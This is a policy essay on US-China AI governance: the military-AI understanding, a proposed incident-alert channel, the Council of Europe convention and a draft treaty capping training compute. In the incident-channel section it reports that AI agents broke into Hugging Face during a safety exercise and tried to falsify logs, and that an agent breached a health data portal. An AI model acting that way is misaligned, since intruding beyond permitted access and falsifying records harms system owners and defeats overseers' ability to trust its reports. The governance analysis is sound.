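Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

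China has not clearly confirmed the understanding. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general aim that does not mention military decisions.

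An earlier statement had firmer support. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* noted. If China's army later handed a major decision to a machine, an American official could quote China's own summary if the decision concerned nuclear weapons, but would otherwise have only Bessent's recollection. Nixon's officials were in much the same position after Sato's visit in 1969.

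Even a confirmed understanding would leave much undecided. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. For example, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision but may not have made it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

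Both governments had promised an exchange under the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Experts had expected it around the Shenzhen summit, and the two presidents discussed AI there. Since the governments never published a format for the exchange, either could count that conversation as the exchange.

### What the incident channel needs

Neither government has said which agency will run the channel. Bessent proposed it in talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). But the Treasury and He's trade negotiators have no particular way to learn that an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles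 Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each of the two governments would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo also expected them to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

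A warning would pass from a company to a domestic agency, then to the foreign agency, and in the worst cases to the two leaders. The reporting rules would have to specify who must report, how quickly, and what the domestic agency may share abroad. If a company hides an incident or notices it late, the channel fails even though both governments want it to work. Japan's trade ministry had the same difficulty with its chip makers in 1986.

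Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the trigger could be accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Triolo suggested it could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In July 2026, for example, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

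The channel is better suited to reporting accidents than attacks, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to announce it. Even when reporting an accident, an official may worry about how the other side will use the information. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese agency that reported an accident at one of those firms might expect new sanctions. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

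Officials could also neglect the channel without opposing it. Trump's advisers disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, and Bessent favours modest, voluntary rules. If incident reporting is voluntary, the Treasury will be able to warn Beijing only about incidents that companies choose to disclose.

### A convention that can start without the largest powers

One international AI treaty is legally binding on the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the power of AI systems. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

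The Council of Europe's AI convention must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May, and only for the signatories that had ratified it.

The United States signed the treaty in 2024, but a signature does not count towards the five ratifications needed to bring it into force. The country seems unlikely to ratify under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The low threshold stops one reluctant government from holding up the others, which is sensible for a treaty about how each state treats people under its own jurisdiction. A limit on frontier AI with the same threshold would achieve little, since five small countries could bring it into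 force without changing what any leading company does.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which the paper says could take decades.

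The main limit is on the computing used to train a model, which they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system.

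To enforce the agreement, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Rough arithmetic shows why the chosen number is small. Suppose one H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. A hidden cluster of sixteen could reach 10²² FLOP and break the rule on approval in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban. A thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in less than 12 days, so the inspectors' main task would be to find clusters of hundreds or thousands.

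Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could show whether an owner was training a new model or only running an existing one. The United States and China would each keep the right to verify compliance independently, and intelligence agencies would help look for undeclared chips.

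The coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. It would impose export controls and sanctions on countries that stayed outside, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, creating some risk of authoritarian abuse and exposing secrets to inspectors. They prefer these drawbacks to a race that they think could end in human extinction.

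### How members could leave

Much less work has gone into how such an agreement would end. Finke quotes one condition for ending it from the Scher draft, an "established consensus" among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence are effective. He then asks what kind of condition governments would accept if the NATO countries and China had signed a cap and a few weaker AI developers had not.

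Finke judges each option by four standards, in this order of importance:

- It should reflect whether the dangers have really fallen.
- It should leave governments enough freedom to change their minds.
- Everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- It should have worked in earlier treaties.

A fixed term does well on the last two, but it would expire on schedule even if AI had not become safer. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could also spend the final year preparing to train much larger models. A panel of experts would follow the danger more closely, but governments might disagree with its judgement, or refuse to join if its decisions could bind them. Companies would work hard to pass whatever test the panel set, whether or not they had dealt with the underlying risk.

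He recommends keeping the cap in place for a fixed period while a new organisation, founded at the start, works out criteria for safe development. After that, those criteria would determine when the cap could rise. A member could still withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. Similar clauses in older treaties have caused disputes, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

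He bases his proposed notice period of four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the agreement before that country can overtake them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the quickest planned gigawatt site will take 12. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free at about the time a very fast builder finished.

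This depends on noticing the construction at once. If satellites or spies took two months to find the site, the member would be free two months late. It also depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a limit near what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today, and he warns that smaller facilities could be built faster. Under the Scher draft, an outsider could reach the limit with a thousand chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, in an existing building, so four months could be too long to wait.

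If a shorter notice period let members leave in a few weeks, each would have reason to keep a training run prepared in case another left first. A higher cap with a longer notice period might be more stable, but it would also permit more dangerous models.

### Approval in Washington and Beijing

Suppose that an American president and China's leader both accepted the Scher draft. The American president would presumably submit it as a treaty, since an executive agreement resting on his own powers could not override existing statutes or pay for inspections. These bodies could then block it:

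| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a text | The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department | The drafting ministries, the State Council and the Party's Central Committee |
| Consenting to be bound | 34 of 100 senators | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
| Signing the ratification | The president | The president and the foreign minister |
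| Law and money | Either chamber of Congress | The State Council, or the Standing Committee if the law must change |
| Carrying it out | BIS, the intelligence agencies and any new inspectorate | The industry and internet regulators, the army and the security services |

An AI accord would face several objections in Washington. The Pentagon might refuse to let Chinese inspectors near computers it shares with civilian firms. The Senate would have to agree to give up a US lead over China that Finke puts at about seven months. Congress would then have to write a criminal ban on some kinds of research, which someone would almost certainly challenge in court as a limit on free speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to keep a register of chips, including many it has never had to license because they never left the country.

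China holds fewer public votes, but approval there would not necessarily be easier. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has objected to measures that restrict its ability to catch up. A common ceiling would hold back both countries equally, and a government in second place might well prefer that to the present rules. But China's security services would have to accept foreigners inside the country's data centres, and outsiders would probably never learn whether they had objected.

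A simple calculation shows how several likely approvals can add up to an uncertain one. Take six: the American security agencies, the Senate, both chambers of Congress on the implementing law, the State Council, the Central Committee and the Standing Committee. Give each a 90% chance of saying yes. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all six agree is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

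The agreement has a 53% chance, even though every body is very likely to support it.

These decisions are unlikely to be independent, especially in China, where the State Council and the Standing Committee would be very unlikely to reject what the Party leadership had approved. If the three Chinese decisions count as one, four approvals remain and the chance of getting them all rises to 66%. American decisions are also linked, because senators listen to the Pentagon and those who vote for a treaty will usually vote to carry it out.

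The links can also work against the agreement, because one event, such as a spying scandal, can lose several approvals at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis between the two countries. Each of the six approves 98% of the time in calm conditions and 58% in a crisis, so each still has an overall chance of 90%. The agreement now passes 72% of the time overall, compared with 53% if the six decided independently. It passes 89% of the time in calm conditions but only 4% in a crisis.

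The 90% figure is invented and is surely too high for the Senate. If the Senate's chance is 50%, the other five stay at 90%, and the decisions are independent, the overall chance falls to 30%. Winning over the most reluctant body would raise that chance more than reassuring the five friendly ones.

A wider membership would make the agreement less likely to take effect if every member had to ratify it first. NATO has 32 members, so Finke's group has 33 countries. Even if each had a 98% chance of ratifying, all 33 would do so only about half the time. The sensible rule would require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps a few chip-making countries, and let the others join later.

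### Better algorithms, new rivals and accidents

A cap on computing does not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of operations. If C is the cap and researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every h years, then after t years a run at the cap is worth this much at the methods of the signing date:

E = C × 2^(t/h)

The rates below are illustrative, with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

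| Years after signing | Needs halve every year | Needs halve every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, companies could match the training of DeepSeek-R1 within two years without breaking the cap. To keep AI capabilities from advancing for five years, the members would have to cut the cap to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, not far above the level at which monitoring begins.

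This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. The slower column shows how much that could help, but it is also the hardest part of their plan to check, because inspectors can count chips, while a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics. Similarly, when the naval powers limited battleships, engineers turned to cruisers.

A country outside the agreement could also make it pointless by catching up with its members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would probably fail if they argued that changed circumstances released them from the agreement, so they would have to enforce the limit on outsiders or withdraw.

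Enforcing an accord against outsiders looks possible while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but export agencies would need to check buyers more carefully than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did when it approved sales to firms with empty offices. Enforcement would also become harder each year. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen.

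An accident could instead persuade reluctant officials to accept limits. The Hugging Face attack is an early, limited test of this. Calls for independent safety evaluations grew more urgent afterwards, according to The Straits Times, and within about two months the United States had proposed the incident channel. In November, VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wanted Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence". But Trump still refused to negotiate limits, and one representative's support falls far short of the 67 Senate votes a treaty would need.

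A worse accident might have a larger effect, though not always a helpful one. Support for a limit would probably grow if an American system caused the damage in America, but if a Chinese system did, many senators would conclude that the United States needed to stay ahead. Any support an accident created might also fade before a vote, since presidents can take years just to send a treaty to the Senate. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to prepare a text now, so that leaders have something to negotiate over when they want a treaty.

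### Whether governments would want a limit

Leicht's reading of the 1922 naval treaty suggests that good arguments will not be enough while the leading countries can still afford to race. In AI, the United States and China evidently can. Trump says slowing down would help China catch up. Even Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay calling for a slowdown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

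Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a discussion VOA covered that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In his view, neither country therefore has much reason to freeze the race. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

Treaty advocates answer that a race to superintelligence has no winner if nobody can control the result. Scher and colleagues argue that many experts accept a 10% estimate for the chance of extinction, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They add that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or cyberattacks.

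This is a fair reply to Leicht, because a government can decide against a race because it doesn't want to win, as well as because it cannot afford to compete. But the reply holds only if leaders in both countries come to believe in the danger, and there is little evidence that they will. Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. In support, he notes that leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement on extinction, and that any government willing to negotiate a limit would probably share their view. But the signatures of prominent researchers and executives don't show what the Pentagon or the Central Committee would accept, and either body could block a treaty.

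Governments might also reach smaller agreements without fearing extinction. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while they continued to build them. Governments that reject a halt to AI development could still want to know when each other's AI agents escape, or to keep AI out of nuclear command.

### Ways to make an agreement last

Bringing agencies in early would help most where they have information that leaders lack. BIS could tell negotiators how many chips it can trace, and the Pentagon could identify the facilities it would never open to inspectors. Leaders would then learn before signing which terms were unacceptable. But a consulted agency has a reason to exaggerate its objections, as legislatures do in Kibris's model, and may also use the opportunity to block the proposal. A president who wants an agreement would have to ask each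 agency which terms would satisfy it, and be ready to overrule some of them.

Congress could pass some of the necessary laws before any treaty exists. A duty to report serious AI incidents would give US officials information to share through the US-China channel, and a register of large chip clusters would help with export controls. Both would be useful even if the talks failed, so legislators could support them without trusting Beijing. Congress could also approve a larger agreement by statute, as it did with NAFTA, instead of as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. A statute would need fewer Senate votes, but a future president could probably still withdraw from the agreement.

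Staged duties would let each government see the other comply before it gave up anything important. Scher and colleagues have drawn up a staged version of their plan. A cautious sequence might begin with incident reports, then add a shared count of chips, then monitoring of large training runs, and finally caps on those runs. The danger is that later stages depend on earlier ones that may never be completed. In the 1994 deal with North Korea, the inspections American sceptics most wanted were not due until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. An AI agreement should therefore put verification near the beginning. Legislatures should also approve the later stages in advance, because a separate vote on each would give opponents several more chances to stop the agreement.

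Scheduled revisions let a cap account for better algorithms. The rule for what happens when members fail to agree is especially important. If the cap falls by a set percentage each year unless both governments vote to keep it, a deadlock will tighten the limit, whereas a cap that stays the same until both vote to cut it will let models improve during a deadlock. The designers of the 2015 Iran deal used the same idea to keep a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. An automatic cut that is too steep would push members to withdraw, so the schedule would have to follow measured progress in algorithms, and the two governments would argue over the measurements.

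The Scher draft is strongest where verification does not require either side to believe the other. Both sides would have inspectors at the chips and keep gathering their own intelligence. Other proposals would also give members joint control of electronic keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt a violator's work. Finke does not rely on such keys and assumes that members would be deterred mainly by the damage to their reputations. Shared keys would deter cheating much more strongly, but they would also let one government switch off another's data centres in an unrelated dispute, and it seems unlikely that either country's military would agree to that.

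Physical inspection is possible sooner because it needs no new technology, but it would still leave algorithms largely unchecked. An agreement that relied only on chip inspections could hold as long as AI development required large numbers of chips. Its members would need to decide beforehand what to do once that changed.
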